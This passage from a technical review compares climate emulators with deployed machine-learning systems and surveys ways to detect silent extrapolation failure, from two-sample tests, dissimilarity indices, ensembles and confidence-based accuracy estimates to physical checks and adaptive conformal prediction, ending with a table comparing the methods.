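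CheckerBoard raises a more serious ethical problem than a holdout group because it deliberately gives some people wrong predictions. A bank using it would have to treat some reliable borrowers as risky. Mixing its predictions with those of the real model reduces this harm but makes feedback harder to detect, especially once the model has pushed the population to a stable state. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore suggest starting with CheckerBoard alone and gradually shifting cases to the model. Most of the wrong predictions would then come at the beginning, which might be tolerable for film recommendations but hardly for medical treatment.

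### How far the climate comparison holds

An experiment on people can go out of date because people adapt. Search users might learn to distrust the top result, and teachers might stop believing a school's predictions. This is a reason to keep a small holdout group permanently instead of running one trial before release. The laws of physics, by contrast, stay the same as the planet warms, so what a climate emulator learns about carbon dioxide from a good simulation should remain true in 2080.

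Climate scientists can also run experiments in simulators that would be impossible or disastrous in reality. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who could simulate people's responses well enough could retrain repeatedly without involving the real world, but few social settings have such a simulator. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) presents a generator of artificial data streams in which the cause of each shift is known, and finds that different causes leave different patterns. These streams are useful for testing detectors, but they can't establish how actual borrowers or patients will react. However, unlike climate scientists, who have only one planet, a website's developers can run thousands of real experiments.

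The changes also differ in speed. The median Alpine catchment warmed by 1.4 °C between periods centred more than 35 years apart, while AI-written or AI-edited text grew from almost none of the web to an estimated 24% of pages in about four years. If a company replaces its model every few months, a year-long holdout will measure the effect of a model that is no longer in use.

Deployed systems receive fresh outcomes, unlike projections for 2080. For example, a hospital learns within a month whether it predicted a readmission correctly. This is a large advantage, but only if the hospital can tell what would have happened without the model. Otherwise, it may mistake the benefit of follow-up care prompted by the model for a fall in patients' underlying risk, and more data will make it more confident in that mistake.

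The best argument for applying the climate results to AI systems is that both share the same central mathematical problem. When two possible causes always change together, no model can separate their effects from the data alone, whether the causes are ocean temperature and carbon dioxide or a pupil's mark and a predicted score. In both settings, the solution is to vary one cause independently, and Clark and colleagues' experiments are unusually clean evidence that this works in a large neural network.

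The best argument against this comparison is that the climate emulator had a fixed target. Researchers could vary carbon dioxide over a 64-fold range and check the results against the same simulator. A company can ethically vary its predictions only a little, for some of its users, and the response may change once everyone uses the system. The climate work is therefore a good guide to designing an experiment, but the emulator's small error after the repair is almost no evidence of how accurately a company could predict the effects of a full release.

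## Detecting silent extrapolation failure

A flood forecaster has to decide whether to trust a model before the river rises. At that point, any sign that the model is failing has to come from its inputs, its outputs, or physical relations that the outputs should obey.

### Comparing new inputs with the training data

A two-sample test estimates whether two batches of data could have come from the same distribution. For their test on ERA5, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues mainly used the energy distance:

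$$\mathrm{ED}(F,G)=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

Here X and X′ are independent draws from distribution F, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from distribution G. The energy distance is zero only if F and G are the same.

In the two-input evaporation example, suppose the record contains two kinds of day in equal numbers, with temperature and energy (T, R) of (10, 10) and (20, 20). A new batch contains equal numbers of (10, 20) and (20, 10). For T alone, the average difference is 5 between the record and the new batch and 5 within each, so the energy distance is 2 × 5 − 5 − 5 = 0. For T and R together, every recorded day is 10 away from every new day, while two random days from the same group are 7.07 apart on average, so the energy distance is 20 − 7.07 − 7.07 = 5.86. Testing the inputs together can reveal a new combination that separate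 tests would miss.

To see whether chance could explain the result, an analyst pools the days, randomly splits them into two batches and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a distance at least as large as the original. With enough data, even a trivial shift gives a tiny p-value. The distance is also only loosely related to the loss of accuracy, as the seasonal tests of climate emulators showed.

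A two-sample test needs a batch of inputs, so it can't judge a single day. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, score each new input separately. They put all the input variables on a common scale, multiply each by its importance to the model, and measure the distance d from the new point k to the nearest training point. Dividing by the average distance between training points gives the dissimilarity index:

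$$\mathrm{DI}_k=\frac{d_k}{\bar d}$$

They then calculate the same index for every training point. Cross-validation splits the training data into groups and tests a model on each group after training it on the others, so they ignore neighbours in the point's own group. They set the limit at the 95th percentile of these values. New points below it form the area of applicability, where the model's average error should match its cross-validation error. According to *waywiser* (2023), a description of software for spatial models, the version published in 2021 sets the limit at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.

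Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, using random forests (averages of many decision trees) trained on 25 to 100 locations. Inside the area of applicability, the actual error differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average, partly because they chose the 95th percentile for giving the best match on those same simulations. In one task, where the outcome ranged from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The simulated outcomes depended closely on the inputs, so gaps in the training data caused most of the error. They expect the index to track errors less well in harder tasks.

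The method can catch the day with T = 24 and R = 20 that passed a range check on each input. Suppose the record has one day at each whole number from 0 to 30, always with T = R, and both inputs matter equally to the model. Neighbouring days are 1.4 apart, and the new day is 2.8 from the nearest of them, so it falls outside the area. If the record had days only at 0, 5, 10 and so on, neighbours would be 7.1 apart, which would set a looser limit. The new day would be 4 from the nearest one and would count as familiar, even though the model with a = 0.5 is wrong by 2 in both cases.

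The index also uses only the nearest training point, so one isolated point counts as much as a dense cluster. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of nearby training points to help distinguish the two.

### What inputs can't reveal

No test on inputs can detect a pure conditional shift, in which only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Suppose the weather over a catchment has the same distribution before and after a town paves its fields. Any statistic calculated from the weather, however elaborate, then also has the same distribution. This includes a fixed model's predictions and confidence scores, because the model calculates them from the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests in two domains, none of its monitoring system's indicators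 changed at all under such a shift.

An operator can sometimes solve this problem by collecting more inputs. If the monitor also received measurements of paved area from satellite images, the paving would appear as an input shift.

Input tests can also raise false alarms. If T rises by 4 while R stays the same, the model with a = 0 is still exactly right, but the energy distance is the same as it would be for a model with a = 1, because the test doesn't use the model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring practice, notes that the shifts such tests detect may not affect performance.

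### Confidence scores and internal features

Many out-of-distribution detectors use what a trained classifier computes for each input. Some flag an input when the classifier gives no class a high probability. Others flag an input when its features, usually the numbers in the network's last internal layer, are far from those of the training data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither approach measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained only to separate trucks from cars doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If the dog has the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier may assign a high probability to "truck".

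One study tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, with the confidence threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. In a smaller experiment, the study trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Feature distance barely separated the dogs from familiar images, with an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training on examples of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes.

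Part of this critique matters less for silent failure, because an operator mainly needs to know whether a prediction is wrong, and a new input may do no harm. But a classifier that labels a dog a truck with high probability has failed silently, and confidence scores often miss such errors.

Detector scores also need checking. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a widely used benchmark included a class from the training data among its supposedly unfamiliar images. This error made a good detector look worse than chance, and correcting it raised the detector's AUC from 0.326 to 0.911.

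### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

Another approach is to train several copies of a model with different random seeds and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This works only for errors on which the copies differ. In the two-input example, for instance, copies that all end at a = b = 0.5 make identical predictions, which are wrong by 2 after 4 degrees of warming.

Small random starting weights help only a little. Training leaves the difference between a and b unchanged, so if a and b start at most 0.1 apart, a ends between 0.45 and 0.55. After the warming, the copies' predictions are between 1.8 and 2.2 too high. An operator would see the copies disagree by at most 0.4 and might conclude that the forecast was accurate to within a few tenths.

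Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, measured this problem by training ten LSTMs on 1980–2005 data from 269 river catchments in western Canada and testing them on data from 2013–2022. For each group of days, they divided the standard deviation of the errors by the ensemble's spread, with a small correction for having only ten members. The ratio would be 1 if the spread accounted for all of the error.

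| Days in the test period | Errors relative to spread |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flows | 2.1 |
| Above the training period's 90th percentile | 5.7 |
| Above its 99th percentile | 10.4 |
| Above its maximum | 17.9 |

The spread grew with the errors, but too slowly. The slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.30, so the errors grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the spread doubled. Multiplying the spread by a constant can't correct this.

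The 17.9 figure probably overstates what a forecaster would experience, because Gallant and Wilson chose those days by their observed flow, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. When they grouped days by predicted flow, which a forecaster knows in advance, the ratio for the top tenth was 4.3 instead of 5.8. River gauges are also less accurate in extreme floods, and errors in the weather data affect all ten copies equally. Even so, with a ratio of 4.3, a forecaster who trusted the spread would badly underestimate the risk of a large error.

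The same ensemble ranked its predictions well from most to least reliable. Much of this skill came from errors being larger when rivers are high, since ranking the predictions by predicted flow worked almost as well. The ensemble would have scored well on a standard ranking check even though its error estimates were several times too small.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Importance weighting estimates a model's average error on new inputs from its errors on old ones. Suppose a model gets 5% of mild days and 20% of warm days wrong, and 90% of the days on record are mild and the rest are warm. Its average error rate is 6.5%. If half of the new days are warm, reweighting the old results gives 12.5%. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes, the method assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. It also can't estimate the error rate for a kind of day that isn't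 on record.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* introduced average thresholded confidence, which uses a classifier's confidence scores to estimate its accuracy on new examples. If the classifier is right on 80% of held-back examples, the developer finds the score that 80% of those examples exceed. If only 65% of new examples exceed that score, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

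In tests on image and text datasets, the confidence method's estimates were typically within 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points of the true accuracy. When the new data contained unfamiliar subgroups of known classes, such as new breeds of a familiar animal, the average error was much larger, ranging from about 7 to 18 points across four datasets even for the better version of the method. Estimating accuracy from the disagreement between two trained copies of a model was usually worse still. On one set of product reviews, it was off by 18 points, compared with 1.6 for the confidence method.

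The same paper proves that past data and new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if they also determine the new relation between inputs and outcomes. Someone who knew that relation could build the best possible predictor directly.

### Physical checks as a condition of release

Known physical relations can reveal errors that confidence scores and ensembles miss. In the two-input example, a developer who knows that evaporation depends only on energy can raise T alone and check whether the prediction stays the same. This test exposes the error that all the copies share, and the developer can run it before release without collecting new outcomes.

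Li and colleagues propose their HydroTuring benchmark as a test of this kind before a river model goes into operation. It generates new weather for each run, so a model can't have memorised the answers. But requiring a perfect result would block every practical model. Of the 28 models the researchers could score on at least five probes, only the three exact reference models passed everything. The researchers also couldn't score 49% of the model-probe combinations, because many models don't output the necessary quantities, such as soil water. A developer would need to choose in advance which probes matter for the intended use, and treat a missing score as a gap in the evidence instead of a pass.

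An operator can also check whether a model conserves quantities such as energy while it runs. For example, monitoring the energy budget could have detected the climate emulator ACE2-SOM's sudden jump to a warmer climate, even without a correct simulation for comparison.

These checks apply only where someone knows what the response should be. Physical laws can determine this for water and energy, but no comparable law describes how borrowers or patients should respond to a score. Developers also need to repeat the checks after retraining, because a new model with the same accuracy on past data may respond differently.

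### Monitoring errors as outcomes arrive

Once outcomes arrive, an operator can measure the model's errors and so detect a conditional shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The simplest monitor compares recent average error with a limit. But frequent checking makes false alarms likely. If each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is 99.4%.

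Sequential monitoring avoids this with a confidence sequence, a running range for the true average error that stays valid however often the operator checks it. The alarm sounds when the lower end of the range exceeds the limit. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a version that works without outcomes by replacing missing losses with substitutes calculated from the inputs. The substitutes have to be informative about the real losses, which is hard to verify after a shift.

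Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a range around each new prediction. If 90% of a river model's recent errors were below 8 cubic metres per second, a range of 8 on either side of the next prediction should contain the outcome about 90% of the time. This guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable, so it doesn't hold when there is a warming trend.

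Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after each outcome. Let α be the intended miss rate and α_t the rate used to set the range at time t. Their update is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

where err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and so widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits balance one miss.

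They prove that after T predictions, for any sequence of data,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

The proof relies on α_t not drifting far. If it falls below 0, the range becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, so α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. Since α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ, its rises after hits and falls after misses have to balance in the long run.

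With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 daily forecasts, the guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 28%, and it takes about 50 years to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target. Actual convergence is usually much faster. On stock prices, the adaptive method kept its coverage close to 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed version failed. In simulations, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that coverage fell to about 84% with a fixed method but stayed near 90% with the adaptive one.

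### Why average coverage can hide failure

Suppose a river floods on 20 days in 1,000. A 90% coverage target allows 100 misses, so a forecaster could miss all 20 flood days and 80 ordinary days and still meet the target exactly. Useless ranges can also meet it, such as ranges that are infinitely wide on nine days out of every ten and empty on the tenth.

*Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids*, a 2026 study, mapped flash-flood risk in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh using conformal prediction with a fixed 90% coverage target. On the 2023 test data, coverage was 82.9% overall and 96.3% in the low-risk class, but only 45.3% in the high-risk class and 59.3% in the very-high-risk class. The study attributes this to errors in the radar-derived records of past floods, which may be right, but a user who knew only the overall figure would have had little warning that coverage was so low in those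 two classes.

The adaptive method has a similar weakness. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five-day forecasts from GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS for 2022–2024, adjusting each place and variable separately. The ensembles' original ranges were generally too narrow. After the adjustment, average coverage was almost exactly 90%. On days when the weather variable exceeded its 95th percentile for the place and date, coverage for temperature improved but stayed too low, and coverage for precipitation barely improved. Asch and colleagues point out that the guarantee doesn't extend to these extremes.

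Some of that shortfall is unavoidable because the extreme days were chosen by their outcome. In the earlier ideal temperature forecast, the standard deviation is 4 °C for the predictable part and 2 °C for the unpredictable part. The correct 90% range extends 3.3 °C on either side of the forecast, but on days that turn out 10 °C above normal, it contains the outcome only 76% of the time. Grouping days by the forecast, as with the flood map's risk classes, is a fairer test and closer to what a user needs.

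No method can guarantee the right coverage for every kind of input without further assumptions. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, look for local failures by training a classifier to predict from the inputs whether the outcome will fall inside the predicted range. If the classifier does better than a constant prediction of 90%, coverage must vary between inputs. The test needs enough outcomes of the important kind, so a few floods may not be sufficient.

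Failures can also cluster in time. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 40% for 100 steps out of 7,000, the overall rate rises by only 0.4 points. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) therefore reports the worst coverage error over any stretch of 100 or 250 steps. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) presents a later method with guarantees for shorter periods, but these guarantees also cover averages over time rather than over floods.

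### Late, missing and altered outcomes

A forecaster learns the result of a five-day forecast only after five days, so each correction is at least five days late. El Halabi and Brandt show that the adaptive method then behaves like five separate sequences, each updated every fifth day. With the same settings as before, the limit on the coverage error after T forecasts grows from 181/T to 905/T. After 10,000 forecasts, the limit is 9 percentage points instead of 1.8.

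The practical effect of the delay depends on how long errors persist. If each day's error has a correlation of 0.95 with the previous day's, the correlation falls to about 0.60 after 10 days and 0.13 after 40. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the ratio of the delay to the persistence time predicted performance well when errors persisted in this way. It was less reliable when only the size of the errors persisted, or when the process switched between regimes. For a projection of the 2050s, the delay is decades, so there are no outcomes yet to correct it with.

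Monitoring can check predictions only for cases with known outcomes, which excludes, for example, applicants whom a bank refused. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that if any kind of shift is possible, inputs alone can't certify that prediction sets contain the true outcome often enough for each class, and that an audit with known outcomes can supply the missing information.

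Such an audit has to include enough rare cases. Estimating a miss rate of about 10% to within 3 points takes roughly 380 of them. If floods occur on 1% of days, a random sample would need about 38,000 days to include 380 flood days, so sampling high-risk days more heavily is better.

Acting on a model's predictions can also change the outcomes. If a dam operator releases water because of a forecast and prevents the flood, a monitor will record a false alarm. Adaptive conformal prediction would then adjust its range to fit rivers under the operator's control, and that range could be wrong on a day when the reservoir is full. Self-fulfilling predictions have the opposite effect, since the harm they cause can make the model look accurate. Running the same monitors on a randomized holdout group, where no one acts on the predictions, can reduce both problems.

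The table compares the methods by the failures they can detect.

| Method | Catches | Misses | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on inputs | new mixtures and combinations of inputs | conditional shift; whether the shift does harm | a batch of recent inputs |
| Distance to training data | single unfamiliar inputs | conditional shift; gaps in a sparse record | training data and the importance of each input |
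| Confidence and feature detectors | inputs that resemble no known class or several | errors made with high confidence | one trained classifier |
| Ensemble disagreement | errors on which the copies differ | errors that all copies share | several trained copies |
| Accuracy estimates without outcomes | falling average accuracy on familiar kinds of case | conditional shift; new kinds of case | old outcomes and an assumption about the shift |
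| Conservation and perturbation tests | physically wrong responses, including reliance on the wrong one of two linked inputs | errors where nobody knows the right response | physical knowledge and the relevant outputs |
| Outcome monitoring | rising average error, including from conditional shift | rare failures; harm hidden by self-fulfilling predictions | prompt and complete outcomes |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | ranges that are too narrow or too wide on average | misses concentrated in extremes or short periods | prompt and complete outcomes |
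| Outcome monitoring in a holdout group | errors and benefits that the model's own use hides | rare failures in a small group | permission to withhold the model at random |
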